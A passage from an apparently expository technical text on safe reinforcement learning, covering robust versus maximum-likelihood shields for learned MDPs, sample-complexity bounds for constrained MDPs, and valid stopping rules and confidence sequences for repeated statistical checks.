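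The safety model leaves out details that affect only the reward, which are the buffer level in the alternative media-streaming task and the coins in both versions of Pacman. Leaving out the coins is essential because they can form about 268 million patterns on the 28 free cells for every arrangement of Pacman and the ghost.

### Sampling and training

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues used a simulator to sample every action in every state equally often, with between 10 and 20,000 samples per state-action pair. For media streaming, the largest sample size amounts to

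1,040 states × 2 actions × 20,000 samples = 41.6 million samples

The smallest sample total is 20,800. The medic rule multiplies the number of gridworld states by 22 but requires no extra samples, because the transitions of the rule's automaton are known. With five actions, both gridworld versions require 22.5 million samples at the top of the range.

Both robust shields had an overall confidence of 95%, which is harder to achieve when the support (the set of possible transitions) is unknown. In media streaming, the buffer changes by at most one packet per step, so each action has at most three possible next states and the model has at most 6,240 transitions. A planner without that knowledge has to divide its error probability among 1,040² × 2, or about 2.2 million, possible transitions. With large samples, this makes each interval about 25% wider. The planner also needs enough data to rule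 out the transitions that cannot occur.

The agents learned with PPO, the algorithm from the earlier known-model tests. At each step, the agent proposes two actions and a probability for choosing between them. The program sets the budgets for the next states by raising each state's minimum budget by the same margin, as far as the current budget allows. If the proposal doesn't fit within the budget, the program substitutes a precomputed safe choice. Equal margins are safe but not always the best way to divide the budget, so part of any lost reward may come from this shortcut rather than from uncertainty about the model.

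### What the four shields achieved

The maximum-likelihood shield often failed to reach the required safety level with small and moderate samples, while frequently earning high rewards, for example in Pacman. The two-route example shows the same pattern.

Both robust shields met the safety requirement at every sample size for which Hamel-De le Court and colleagues could build them. With few samples, the violation rate was well below the limit and the agents earned less reward than they could have. With more samples, the robust agents used more of the permitted risk, and their rewards approached those of the known-model agent.

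With the smallest samples, sometimes no robust shield existed to test. In slippery Pacman, for instance, the uncertainty sets were so large that no policy met the limit in the worst case.

The danger level in the alternative media-streaming task shows how this can happen. Under the slow action, the level falls with probability 0.5, rises with probability 0.4 and otherwise stays the same. Suppose ten samples match these frequencies exactly. At the confidence level required for a model with about 13,000 transitions, the upper bound on the probability of a rise is about 0.95. A level that rose this often would almost certainly pass 20 within 100 steps, so the planner could not certify even a policy that always chose the slow action. With 20,000 samples, the upper bound would be about 0.416, and even in the worst case the level would fall more often than it rose.

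The standard media-streaming task is a weaker test of the maximum-likelihood shield. The task's safety rule counts the agent's own fast actions, and each one raises the count by exactly one. Errors in the estimated buffer probabilities therefore have little effect on safety.

### How strong the evidence is

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues used 15 evaluation episodes for each safety measurement and averaged over three random seeds. If none of the 45 episodes had a violation, the 95% upper bound on the average violation rate of the three trained agents would be 6.4%. This is far below the 50% limit in four of the environments, where 16 violations in 45 episodes would still show compliance. But it is above the limits for Pacman and the medic rule. Confirming compliance would take at least 59 clean episodes for Pacman and 299 for the medic rule.

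With so few episodes, a safe agent can also look unsafe. In Pacman, an agent with a violation probability of exactly 5% complies with the limit, but it has a 39% chance of at least three violations in 45 episodes, which would put its measured rate above 5%. A single bad result is therefore weak evidence that the maximum-likelihood shield is unsafe. Repeated failures across environments and sample sizes are more convincing, especially since the theory predicts them.

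Forty-five episodes are also too few to detect the slight violations that the theory predicts for the maximum-likelihood shield with large samples, such as a violation probability of 5.2% when the limit is 5%. The shield's good results with large samples therefore don't show that it stays within the limit.

The experiments provide even less evidence about the 95% confidence level, because three seeds give at most three data sets for each setting. Even if all three certificates were correct, a failure rate of up to 63% of data sets could not be ruled out at 95% confidence. The case for the robust shield's guarantee therefore rests on its soundness proof. The experiments do show that the intervals can become narrow enough for a good reward in models with thousands of states.

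### An earlier comparison of learned models

Suilen, Simão, Parker and Jansen had compared robust planning with point estimates four years earlier, in *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes*. Their agents maximised a single objective, such as the probability of reaching a target, with no separate safety limit. The paper's closest check on safety was whether a policy performed at least as well in the real environment as its learned model predicted.

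The experiments tested four ways to learn a model, all with known support. The first used point estimates with a prior. The second used PAC intervals from Hoeffding's inequality with an error probability of 0.01. The third was UCRL2, a reinforcement learning algorithm with its own confidence bounds, modified to produce robust policies. The fourth was linearly updating intervals (LUI), the paper's own method.

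LUI starts with a wide interval for each transition, here from 0.0001 to 0.9999, and treats it as if it came from a small number m of earlier samples. If k of n new samples show the transition, the update is

new lower bound = (m × old lower bound + k) / (m + n)

new upper bound = (m × old upper bound + k) / (m + n)

Initially, m is 10 if the new frequencies agree with the current intervals and 5 if they conflict. Both values increase by n after each update. A bound that conflicts with the data moves faster than one that agrees, so an interval can widen again when new data contradict it.

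The researchers repeated every experiment 100 times on six environments, with up to a million trajectories per run. The environments were:

- a chain of 30 states in which every failed step sends the agent back to the start;
- an aircraft that has to avoid another aircraft;
- a slippery 10 × 10 grid with traps;
- a choice among 99 actions with success probabilities from 0.01 to 0.99;
- a betting game with six rounds, in one version with a win probability of 0.8 and in another with 0.2.

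LUI was the first method to find an optimal policy in every environment, and UCRL2 was the slowest. On the chain, LUI and the PAC intervals led to wrong actions after about five trajectories, but both recovered by about the hundredth. UCRL2 led to a similar mistake after about 1,000 trajectories and took more than 100,000 to recover.

In the unfavourable betting game, only the point estimates led to a suboptimal policy, and the agent needed almost 10,000 trajectories to correct it. The prior behind these estimates puts the probability of winning at 0.5, while the true probability is 0.2. The robust methods did better here because assuming the worst leads to not betting, which is the best policy in this game.

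Point estimates were also the most likely to overestimate the policy's performance. The three interval methods usually gave cautious predictions.

### Narrow intervals without a guarantee

LUI succeeds early, but its intervals do not have guaranteed coverage. If all the data arrive in one batch, an interval is about 10/(n + 10) wide, so its width shrinks in proportion to 1/n. The random error in the observed frequency shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n, so with enough data the interval becomes narrower than the error it is supposed to cover.

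In the two-route example, 600 crashes in 10,000 fast trips would give a LUI interval from 0.0599 to 0.0609. The true value of 0.06 lies inside, but only because the observed frequency happens to match it exactly. With data sets of this size, the interval would contain the true value about 16% of the time.

A robust planner using these intervals would become less reliable with more data. It would choose an unsafe policy for about 5% of data sets with 1,000 samples per route, 31% with 10,000 and 44% with 100,000. The last figure is close to the 50% that results from planning on the estimates alone. LUI can thus be a good way to find a high-performing policy quickly, but it can't be used to certify that the policy meets a strict safety limit.

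The results for the PAC intervals are also hard to interpret, because the printed formula contains an error. It divides the half-width for a single transition by the number of transitions. The union bound requires dividing the error probability instead, which makes the intervals wider. The betting game has 1,502 transitions, so with 1,000 samples per action the correct half-width would be about 0.08, but the printed formula gives about 0.00003. If the program used the same formula, its intervals were almost as narrow as point estimates, and the experiments do not show how valid PAC intervals would have performed.

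### When the probabilities change during learning

Suilen, Simão, Parker and Jansen also tested what happens when the environment changes. On the chain, they swapped the transition probabilities after 100, 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 trajectories, so that the best action became the worst. They likewise switched the betting game from its favourable version to its unfavourable one. The agent followed its preferred exploration policy 80% of the time and otherwise tried other actions, so that it would keep discovering such changes.

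Old data can slow adaptation, because an estimate based on 100,000 samples hardly moves when 100 new ones arrive. The researchers therefore limited m, the weight of the earlier data, to between 20 and 30 in one set of runs and between 200 and 300 in another. At a weight of 20, all the earlier data together counts as much as 20 new samples.

On the chain, LUI was the only method to reach an optimal policy both before and after the change, and it adapted faster with the lower limit on m. The researchers left PAC intervals out of this test because the PAC guarantee requires all samples to come from the same distribution. In a stable environment, however, the limit on m prevents the agent from making full use of a large data set.

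### Other comparisons from 2026

Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026) found in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* that adding a robust shield to planning on maximum-likelihood estimates helped most with small data sets and made little difference with more data. This agrees with the results of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues. In both studies, the robust model used intervals with a PAC guarantee.

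A third comparison from the same year shows that robust intervals are not enough for safety. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) tested shields that are rebuilt during learning, by default every 1,000 episodes. They compared shields built from point estimates, LUI and PAC intervals with a shield built from the true model and with no shield, using five environments and repeating each run 100 times.

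Their shield allows an action if the agent can still keep the probability of a violation over the next 100 steps to at most 5%. It does not count risks that the agent has already taken, so the total risk can exceed 5% even if the intervals are correct. If no action passes the test, the shield allows every action whose risk is within one percentage point of the safest action's.

With LUI intervals and worst-case planning, the final policies had violation probabilities between 0% and 4.5% in four environments, but 8.3% in an aircraft-avoidance task. Brorholt and colleagues explain that the agent visited its first profitable route most often, which narrowed the intervals there and made the route look safer than less explored ones. The shield then kept the agent on this route. It also relied mostly on its fallback rule, because learning how the other aircraft moved took more data than learning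 about the fixed obstacles in the other tasks.

The shields did reduce much larger risks in other tasks. Without a shield, the violation probability was 40.1% in a task with a safe road and a more rewarding but dangerous one, and 99.2% in a task near a gravity well. In the gravity task, the shield based on the true model reduced the violation probability to 4.5%, with a reward of 19.86. The LUI shield reduced it to 3.9%, but the reward was only 8.27.

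Point estimates failed differently from those of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues. In a task that requires getting past a predator, an agent with a point-estimate shield almost never left the area around its start. The likely reason is the prior, which adds nine imaginary observations of every possible next state. In the two-route example, a single crash in 100 slow trips would give an estimated crash probability of 10/118, or 8.5%, instead of the observed 1%.

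The choice between the two roads also shows that better estimates cannot make up for a shield that looks too few steps ahead. Each road takes 100 steps, and every step on the dangerous one carries some risk. When Brorholt and colleagues reduced the shield's horizon to 75 steps or fewer, the agent took the dangerous road and had a violation probability of 40.1%, the same as without a shield. With a horizon of 100 steps, it took the safe road and had no violations.

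## How many samples does a whole safety constraint need?

A safety constraint covers a whole trip, which may have hundreds of steps. Each step can add to the error in the estimated crash probability, so long trips require more accurate transition probabilities than short ones.

### How errors add up over a trip

Let η be the largest total-variation distance between a true next-state distribution and its estimate. This is the largest error in the probability of any event in a single step. For example, if an action leads to a crash with probability 0.02 in one model and 0.03 in the other, and otherwise to arrival, the distance is 0.01.

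Imagine two copies of the robot that follow the same policy, one in the true model and one in the estimated model. While both are in the same state and take the same action, it is possible to draw their next states together so that they match with probability at least 1 − η. The two copies therefore follow the same path for T steps with probability at least (1 − η)ᵀ. If they do, either both crash or neither does. For any event within T steps, this gives

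|true probability − estimated probability| ≤ 1 − (1 − η)ᵀ ≤ Tη

The bound holds for every policy, including one the planner chose using the same data. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, derived the first inequality by tracking how much the two state distributions overlap after each step. The simulation lemma is a standard result on how model errors affect a policy's value. Its usual proofs add the same error at every step, which overstates the total on long trips. With η = 0.01 and T = 100, for instance, Tη is 1 and gives no information, while the first inequality limits the difference to 0.63.

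Suppose a trip has 100 steps and the planner needs the crash probability to within 0.01. The bound Tη requires η to be at most 0.0001. The tighter inequality allows only slightly more, 0.0001005. An example by Lobel and Parr shows that no general bound can improve on the tighter inequality. In one model the robot stays in a safe state forever, and in the other it leaves that state with probability 0.0001 at each step. If leaving means a crash, the two crash probabilities differ by 0.00995 after 100 steps.

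For an action with two possible next states, Hoeffding's inequality requires 184 million samples to achieve this accuracy at 95% confidence. If there are more next states, the planner has to consider every set of them as a possible event, and there are 2^|S| such sets. Applying Hoeffding's inequality to each set and adding up the error probabilities gives a sufficient number of samples per state-action pair:

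n ≥ (|S| ln 2 + ln(|S||A|/δ)) / (2η²)

With 10 states, four actions, δ = 0.05 and η = 0.0001, this is about 680 million samples per state-action pair, or 27 billion in total. Doubling the length of the trip halves the required η, which quadruples the number of samples. If trips have no fixed length, T becomes the average number of steps until the outcome is certain.

A limit on expected total cost is more demanding than a limit on the probability of a single event, because an error in an early transition estimate can affect the predicted cost of every later step. If the cost of each step is between 0 and 1, the error in the expected total can reach about ηT(T − 1)/2. With T = 100 and η = 0.0001, this is 0.495, compared with 0.01 for the probability of a single event.

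### A bound for constrained MDPs

HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues gave an explicit number of samples for a planner with a generative model. Trips last H steps, each step has a reward and N different costs between 0 and 1, and each expected total cost has its own limit. The total number of samples is

(256 |S|² |A| H³ / ε²) · log(12(N + 2)|S||A|H / δ)

With probability at least 1 − δ, the resulting policy has an expected reward within ε of the best possible and exceeds each cost limit by at most ε. Each part of the formula has a separate explanation:

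- |S||A| is the number of state-action pairs, and the planner samples all of them equally often.
- The second factor of |S| comes from making the estimates accurate for all policies at once, because the Bellman operator cannot single out the best one under constraints.
- H³ reflects the way errors build up. The error at each step is proportional to the standard deviation of the value that is still to come. Since the total never exceeds H, the variances over all steps add up to at most H², and the standard deviations to at most H^1.5. The sample size depends on the square of this sum.
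- 1/ε² means that halving the tolerance takes four times as many samples.
- The logarithm comes from dividing δ among all the estimates that have to be correct.

The number of constraints appears only in the logarithm because the planner can use the same samples to estimate every cost. In the example below, going from one constraint to 100 increases the total number of samples by just 28%.

Take 10 states, four actions, trips of 10 steps, one constraint, ε = 0.2 and δ = 0.05. The theorem requires ε to be below (2/9)√(H/|S|), which is 0.222 here, so 0.2 is allowed. The formula gives

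256 × 100 × 4 × 1,000 / 0.04 × log(288,000) ≈ 2.56 billion × 12.6 ≈ 32 billion

This is about 800 million samples for each of the 40 pairs. The tolerance is also large for a crash limit, because with a limit of 0.05, a policy could have a crash probability of up to 0.25. Reducing ε to 0.01 would increase the total to about 13 trillion samples.

The formula gives a sufficient number of samples, which can be far more than necessary. In this example, the simpler argument from the start of this section gives the same guarantee with almost 600 times fewer samples. To estimate the expected cost and reward of every policy to within 0.1, η has to be at most 0.1/45, or about 0.0022. This takes 1.4 million samples per pair, or 55 million in total. The planner can then loosen the limit by 0.1 and pick the best policy in the estimated model. The simpler argument scales with H⁴ instead of H³, but its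 constants are so much smaller that the published formula gives a lower number only for trips of more than about 7,000 steps.

### Accepting small violations

The result of HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues is for relaxed feasibility, which allows a violation of up to ε. Vaswani and colleagues removed the second factor of |S| for discounted rewards and costs. Ignoring constants and logarithms, their method needs

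|S||A| / ((1 − γ)³ε²)

samples in total. This is the same rate as for an MDP without constraints, so no method can improve on it substantially in the worst case.

The method turns the constrained problem into a series of unconstrained ones. In each round, it subtracts λ times the cost from the reward, solves the resulting MDP, and raises λ if the policy's estimated cost is above the limit or lowers it otherwise. The final policy follows one of the policies from these rounds, chosen at random, for the whole trip. Its average cost meets the relaxed limit, but some of the individual policies may not.

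Each round has no constraint, so the proof can use the techniques of Agarwal and colleagues for ordinary MDPs and does not have to cover every possible policy. Vaswani and colleagues restrict λ to a finite grid to apply a union bound over its values. They also add small random amounts to the rewards, which makes the best action in each state unique, so a slight change in the data usually leaves the policy unchanged.

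### The price of allowing no violation

Strict feasibility requires the true cost to be at most b. Suppose the estimated model gives every policy's cost to within α. If the planner keeps the estimated cost at or below b − α, the true cost of its policy is at most b.

The planner may now reject the best safe policy, because its estimated cost can be as high as b + α. The planner can lower this cost by mixing in the safest policy, as in the reward bound for the robust shield. If the slack is ζ, using the safest policy with probability w lowers the highest possible estimated cost to b + α − wζ, which equals b − α when w = 2α/ζ. If the rewards of the two policies differ by at most R, the planner loses at most 2αR/ζ in reward, apart from errors in the estimated rewards.

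To keep this loss below ε, the cost estimates must be accurate to within

α = εζ / (2R)

The number of samples grows with 1/α², and therefore with R²/(ε²ζ²). With discounted rewards between 0 and 1 per step, R is at most 1/(1 − γ). This explains the rate that Vaswani and colleagues proved for strict feasibility:

|S||A| / ((1 − γ)⁵ε²ζ²)

The strict rate is higher than the relaxed one by a factor of 1/((1 − γ)²ζ²), where ζ is the slack. With γ = 0.99, the discounted total cost can be as high as 100. On this scale, a slack of 10 multiplies the number of samples by 100, and a slack of 1 multiplies it by 10,000. The planner doesn't need the value of ζ in advance, because it can estimate ζ to within a factor of two from additional samples, whose number is proportional to |S||A|/((1 − γ)³ζ²).

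Small slack requires many samples when a slight improvement in safety means giving up a lot of reward. Vaswani and colleagues illustrate this with two actions, one slightly over the risk limit and the other equally far under it. For example, if the limit is a crash probability of 0.05, the actions could have crash probabilities of 0.05 + ζ and 0.05 − ζ and rewards of 10 and 0. The best policy that meets the limit uses each action half of the time and earns an average reward of 5. If the planner overestimates the safer action's crash probability, it uses that action too often and loses reward.

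| Slack ζ | Largest error for a reward loss of 0.1 | Samples of the safer action, 95% Hoeffding |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.0016 | 750,000 |
| 0.004 | 0.00016 | 75 million |
| 0.0004 | 0.000016 | 7.5 billion |

This effect does not occur with the robot's two routes. Lowering the limit from 0.05 to 0.02 reduces the slack from 0.04 to 0.01, but each percentage point of permitted risk still adds 0.8 to the reward, so the required accuracy stays the same. The 1/ζ² rate describes the worst case, in which the reward gained per percentage point of permitted risk rises as the slack shrinks.

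Vaswani and colleagues also proved that this worst case is unavoidable. They constructed |S||A| + 1 almost identical problems. Each contains many states where the agent can remain for a while, and the problems differ from a base version only in the probability of remaining after one particular action. A method that guarantees a safe and nearly optimal policy in all of them has to detect this difference, wherever it is. Detecting it takes at least as many samples as the strict rate, apart from constants and logarithms, when the discount factor is close to 1 and ε and δ are small.

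The slack is at most the crash limit, because a crash probability cannot be negative, so a limit of 0.001 leaves a slack of at most 0.001. Rare events have less random variation, which greatly reduced the number of samples needed for a single transition, but the general bounds do not use this fact.

Additional constraints can also reduce the slack. *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (2025) defines it as the largest margin by which a single policy can meet all the constraints at once. If the slow route is well within the crash limit but uses almost all the permitted fuel, the slack is small. Adding a constraint can therefore require many more samples under strict feasibility, even though the number of constraints itself affects the sample count only logarithmically.

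### Long-run averages, large models and online learning

More recent papers found similar rates in other settings. The table leaves out constants and logarithms.

| Setting | Unit | Relaxed feasibility | Strict feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discounted, generative model | transitions | \|S\|\|A\| / ((1 − γ)³ε²) | \|S\|\|A\| / ((1 − γ)⁵ε²ζ²) |
| Long-run average, generative model | transitions | \|S\|\|A\|(B + G) / ε² | \|S\|\|A\|(B + G) / (ε²ζ²) |
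| Linear model with d features, discounted | transitions | d² / ((1 − γ)⁴ε²) | d² / ((1 − γ)⁶ε²ζ²) |
| Online, trips of H steps | trips | \|S\|\|A\|H³ / ε² | \|S\|\|A\|H⁵ / (ε²ζ²) |

The long-run average suits systems that run indefinitely, such as a sensor network with a limit on its average power use. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* replaces the horizon with two quantities. B is an upper limit on the expected time before the process settles into the states it will keep revisiting. G, which the paper writes as H, limits how much total reward or cost can depend on the starting state. The planner needs upper limits on both as inputs, and the rates also require a condition on how much the discounted totals vary. The paper proves a lower bound that matches the strict rate for methods that sample every state-action pair equally often.

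Linear models can handle problems with too many states to sample individually. They describe each state-action pair by d known features, and every transition probability is a linear function of these features. With 50 features, d² is 2,500 regardless of the number of states. *Sample Complexity Bounds for Linear Constrained MDPs with a Generative Model* also gives a general formula for how much more reward may be lost under strict feasibility. Suppose the errors in solving an MDP and in evaluating a policy are at most f. Under relaxed feasibility, the method loses at most 4f in reward and exceeds the limit by at most 6f. Under strict feasibility, it doesn't exceed the limit but can lose up to 16f/(ζ(1 − γ)) in reward. With f = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and slack ζ = 10, the maximum loss rises from 0.04 to 1.6.

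Liu and colleagues proved that learning online, without a generative model, does not increase the rate, although they count whole trips of H transitions. Their relaxed rate matches the lower bound for online learning without constraints. An earlier online method by HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues needed |S|²|A|H²/ε² trips. The rate from Liu and colleagues has one fewer factor of |S| but one more factor of H, and it allows the transition probabilities to differ from step to step. Their method must be given a safe policy and that policy's expected cost. The zero-violation guarantee applies to the final policy, so the learner may still exceed the limit during training.

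For 10 states, four actions, trips of 10 steps and ε = 0.2, the relaxed online rate is a million trips. With a crash limit of 0.05, the slack is at most 0.05, so the strict rate is at least 40 billion trips. These figures leave out constants and logarithms, so they are useful mainly for comparing the two requirements.

### Why experiments use far fewer samples

The largest media-streaming data set in Hamel-De le Court and colleagues' experiments had 41.6 million samples. For a model the size of theirs, with 1,040 states, two actions and trips of 100 steps, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues' formula requires about 4 × 10¹⁸ samples at ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, which is about 100 billion times as many.

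The formula gives a large sample size partly because it sets that size before the planner has seen any data, so the size has to be enough for every MDP with the same numbers of states and actions. It allows for 1,040 possible next states after each action, while the media-streaming task has at most three. It also assumes that errors in any state could matter, even if a good policy rarely visits most states. The constants in the proof increase the sample size further.

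The formula also covers more than safety, because it requires the policy's reward to be within ε of the best possible. A planner that only needs a safety certificate can stop improving its estimates once the worst plausible crash probability is below the limit. Robust planning checks this by applying the actual confidence intervals to the actual MDP.

Suppose a patrol has 100 identical steps, each with a crash probability of 0.0001, and the risk limit for the whole patrol is 0.05. The true risk is about 0.01, which is 0.04 below the limit. A method that prepares for any possible distribution would have to estimate the crash probability of a step to within 0.0004. By Hoeffding's inequality, this takes 11.5 million samples at 95% confidence. But if the planner observes 5,841 steps without a crash, it can conclude at the same confidence that the risk per step is at most 0.000513, which keeps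 the risk for the whole patrol below 0.05. A sample of that size has a 56% chance of containing no crashes. If a crash occurs, the planner needs a larger sample, whose size it must have fixed in advance.

HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues also use intervals that depend on the data. Their half-width for a transition with observed frequency P̂ is the smaller of Hoeffding's and

√(2P̂(1 − P̂)L/n) + 2L/(3n)

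where L is log(4/τ) and τ is the error probability for that transition. For rare outcomes, this is much narrower than Hoeffding's interval, but the sample-size formula does not take advantage of it.

The printed interval is too narrow for outcomes that never appear in the data. In the example with 10 states, τ is about 3.5 × 10⁻⁷, and the upper bound after n samples without the outcome is 10.8/n. If the true probability is just above this bound, the outcome is absent from the sample with probability 2 × 10⁻⁵, more than 50 times the permitted error. A Clopper-Pearson interval avoids this problem.

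The generative-model method and the online method of HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues both reached the optimal reward in experiments on grids with 9 and 25 squares, averaged over 25 runs. The online method consistently did better with fewer samples, probably because it sampled the important state-action pairs most often, while the other method sampled all pairs equally. One of the tasks had a limit of zero on visits to a bad state. Such a task has no slack, so the strict rates give no finite number of samples for it.

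### What sample bounds for robust MDPs measure

The sample-complexity bounds from research on robust reinforcement learning apply to a different problem. In the robust planning described so far, the uncertainty set comes from the data and shrinks as the planner collects more samples. In robust reinforcement learning research, the user chooses the size of the set, usually to allow for differences between a simulator and the real world, and the samples only help to locate its centre.

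Wang, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets*, studied a problem with no separate safety limit. Their uncertainty sets contain every distribution within a Kullback-Leibler divergence of σ from the simulator's. They write this radius as δ, although it is not an error probability. They bound the number of simulator samples needed to find a policy whose worst-case reward is within ε of the best possible worst-case reward.

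For a radius between 0 and 1, the sufficient number of samples is the rate for an ordinary MDP, |S||A|/((1 − γ)³ε²), multiplied by

1 + min(e^(σ/p_min), √σ/p_min, 1/p_min) + √σ/(1 − γ)

up to constants and logarithms. Here p_min is the smallest non-zero transition probability in the simulator. If σ is smaller than both p_min and (1 − γ)², the rate is the same as for an ordinary MDP.

If σ is at least log(1/p_min), the number of samples falls to about |S||A|/p_min and no longer depends on ε. With such a large radius, the adversary can make any possible next state certain. The exact probabilities then have no effect on the worst case, so the planner only has to find out which next states are possible.

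The shape of the set also matters. For sets based on total-variation distance, Wang and colleagues cite an optimal rate of

|S||A| / ((1 − γ)²ε²) · min(1/σ, 1/(1 − γ))

With γ = 0.99 and a radius of 0.1, the sample-complexity rate for a robust MDP is ten times lower than the rate for an ordinary MDP. Finding a nearly optimal robust policy can therefore take fewer samples than finding a nearly optimal policy for an ordinary MDP.

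In the two-route example, a Kullback-Leibler radius of 0.01 around the true probabilities includes crash probabilities of up to 0.096 for the fast route and 0.027 for the slow one. With a crash limit of 0.05, the robot can take the fast route on at most 33% of trips. More data does not raise that share, because the radius stays fixed, whereas intervals learned from 100,000 samples per route allowed 77%. In return, the policy remains safe if the real crash probabilities differ from the simulator's by no more than the radius allows. This assumes that the set has the right centre, so a planner that estimates the centre from samples needs an extra margin for the estimation error.

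## When is it valid to stop sampling?

The guarantees so far assume that the planner fixes the number of samples in advance. But an engineer who cannot yet certify a policy may collect more data and try again. If the decision to stop depends on the results, a 95% interval no longer has a 95% chance of containing the true value.

### Repeated checks on one coin

Suppose an action crashes with probability exactly 5%, and an engineer wants to show with 95% confidence that the crash rate is below 5%. The claim is false, but a test planned for 59 trials that passes only if none of them crashes will still pass with probability 4.8%. Longer planned tests that allow a few crashes have about the same probability of error.

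Now suppose the engineer starts with 59 trials and, whenever the action fails the test, adds enough trials to reach the next test size. To fail at 59 trials and pass at 93, the action must crash exactly once in the first 59 trials and not at all in the next 34. The probability of this is 59 × 0.05 × 0.95⁹², or 2.6%, which raises the total error to 7.5%.

| Trials so far | Crashes allowed | Error of a planned test of this size | Error when checking at every size so far |
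|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| 93 | 1 | 5.0% | 7.5% |
| 124 | 2 | 5.0% | 9.3% |
| 153 | 3 | 4.9% | 10.6% |
| 181 | 4 | 4.9% | 11.7% |

Medical statisticians have long known that checking a trial's results repeatedly makes a false positive more likely. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, calculated how often a trial of two equally good treatments would show a difference at the 5% level in at least one check. The probability is 14% with 5 equally spaced checks, 19% with 10, 37% with 100 and 53% with 1,000. A simulation in *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) gave 37.6% for 100 checks.

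If the checks never end, a false positive is eventually certain. Waiting until the sample seems large enough does not solve the problem. *Always Valid Inference* (2015) simulated users who stopped only when the result was significant and the sample had reached the size that a standard calculator gave for the effect observed so far. Their false positive rate was still more than twice the nominal 5% after 10,000 observations.

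### The same mistake in methods for unknown MDPs

Most methods for statistical model checking of unknown MDPs sample transitions, compute an interval for each transition probability and solve the resulting interval MDP. If the answer is not precise enough, they collect more samples and repeat the process.

Kueffner and colleagues found that most published methods use the full error probability δ in every round, which invalidates their correctness proofs. They list six affected papers:

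- *Guaranteed trade-offs in dynamic information flow tracking games* (2021);
- *PAC statistical model checking of mean payoff in discrete- and continuous-time MDP* (2022);
- *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes* (2022);
- *Strategy synthesis in Markov decision processes under limited sampling access* (2023);
- *Robust control for dynamical systems with non-Gaussian noise via formal abstractions* (2023);
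- *A PAC learning algorithm for LTL and omega-regular objectives in MDPs* (2024).

Two of the four researchers, Weininger and Wienhöft, had each co-written one of these papers. The only earlier method the four describe as sound is by Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger (2019). It divides δ among the rounds, but the original program had a bug that distributed δ incorrectly.

Kueffner and colleagues also studied intervals that contain the observed frequency and shrink at the usual rate of 1/√n, such as Hoeffding and Clopper-Pearson intervals. They proved that, for some transition probability and every sufficiently small δ, a learner that computes a new interval after each sample forever will, with probability one, compute at least one that excludes the true value.

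The proof uses a fair coin and the law of the iterated logarithm, which describes the largest fluctuations of an average. After n flips, the observed frequency of heads repeatedly reaches a distance of about √(log log n / (2n)) from ½. The half-width of a Hoeffding interval is √(log(2/δ) / (2n)). Since log(2/δ) is fixed and log log n grows without limit, the largest fluctuations eventually exceed the half-width.

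This can take a very long time. For a 95% Hoeffding interval, log log n exceeds log(2/δ) only after about 2 × 10¹⁷ samples, although an error can occur by chance much sooner. Kueffner and colleagues found no case in which the existing programs based on Hoeffding's inequality fail reliably, because the inequality is conservative. For Clopper-Pearson intervals, they cite earlier research showing that the error can exceed δ for certain parameters.

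Validity also depends on the stopping rule. The width of a Hoeffding interval depends only on n, so sampling one coin until the interval reaches a chosen width is the same as fixing n in advance. In an MDP, the width of the interval around the final answer usually depends on the outcomes as well, so stopping at a chosen width does not fix n in advance.

In an extreme example from the paper, reaching a goal takes two steps. The first step succeeds with probability p and the second always succeeds, but the learner has so little data on the second step that the interval for its success probability still runs from 0 to 1. The interval for reaching the goal then runs from 0 to the upper bound for the first step. If the required width is p, the learner stops exactly when this upper bound falls below the true value.

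### Dividing δ among planned checks

If the engineer fixes the number of checks beforehand, each check can use a stricter level. By the union bound, five checks at 1% each have a total error of at most 5%. Pocock calculated that for normally distributed data, five checks at 1.58% each also keep the total to 5%, because successive checks share most of their data and so their errors tend to coincide.

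He applied this to a lymphoma trial with five planned checks. At the last check, 31 of 59 patients had responded to one drug combination and 23 of 67 to the other. The difference was significant at the 5% level but not at 1.58%, so the trial was inconclusive.

An unlimited number of checks is also possible if their error probabilities add up to at most δ. One rule halves the error probability at each check, giving δ/2, δ/4, δ/8 and so on. Another gives check number i an error probability of 6δ/(π²i²). Kueffner and colleagues showed that the best achievable precision depends on both the rule and the grid, which is the planned series of sample sizes.

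The table shows the half-width of a Hoeffding interval after 819,200 samples, with δ = 0.05. The doubling grid has checks at 200, 400, 800 samples and so on. The last column shows how fast the width shrinks, ignoring constants.

| Grid | Spending rule | Half-width | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One planned check | All of δ | 0.0015 | √(log(1/δ) / n) |
| Doubling | 1/i² | 0.0024 | √((log log n + log(1/δ)) / n) |
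| Doubling | Halving | 0.0028 | √((log n + log(1/δ)) / n) |
| Every 100 samples | 1/i² | 0.0037 | √((log n + log(1/δ)) / n) |
| Every 100 samples | Halving | 0.0589 | Does not shrink to zero |

The last combination fails because the sample size grows steadily while the error probability falls exponentially. By the 8,192nd check, the remaining error probability is δ/2⁸¹⁹², and further samples would barely narrow the interval. With a crash limit of 0.05, this planner could never certify even an action that never crashed.

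The doubling grid gives narrower intervals, but the gaps between checks keep growing. An engineer who narrowly misses the target at 819,200 samples has to wait until 1,638,400 for the next check.

### Confidence sequences

A confidence sequence avoids these gaps. It gives an interval after every sample, and with probability at least 1 − δ, all the intervals contain the true value. *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (Howard, Ramdas and colleagues, 2018) traces the idea to Darling and Robbins in 1967. It proves that this guarantee is equivalent to requiring that, under every possible stopping rule, the interval at the stopping time misses the true value with probability at most δ. The engineer can therefore look at the data at any time and stop for any reason.

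One way to build a confidence sequence is to test every possible crash probability q continuously and keep the values that the data have not yet ruled out. The test works like a series of bets against q. A player starts with a capital of 1 and, before sample i, uses the earlier samples to predict a crash probability uᵢ. The capital is then multiplied by

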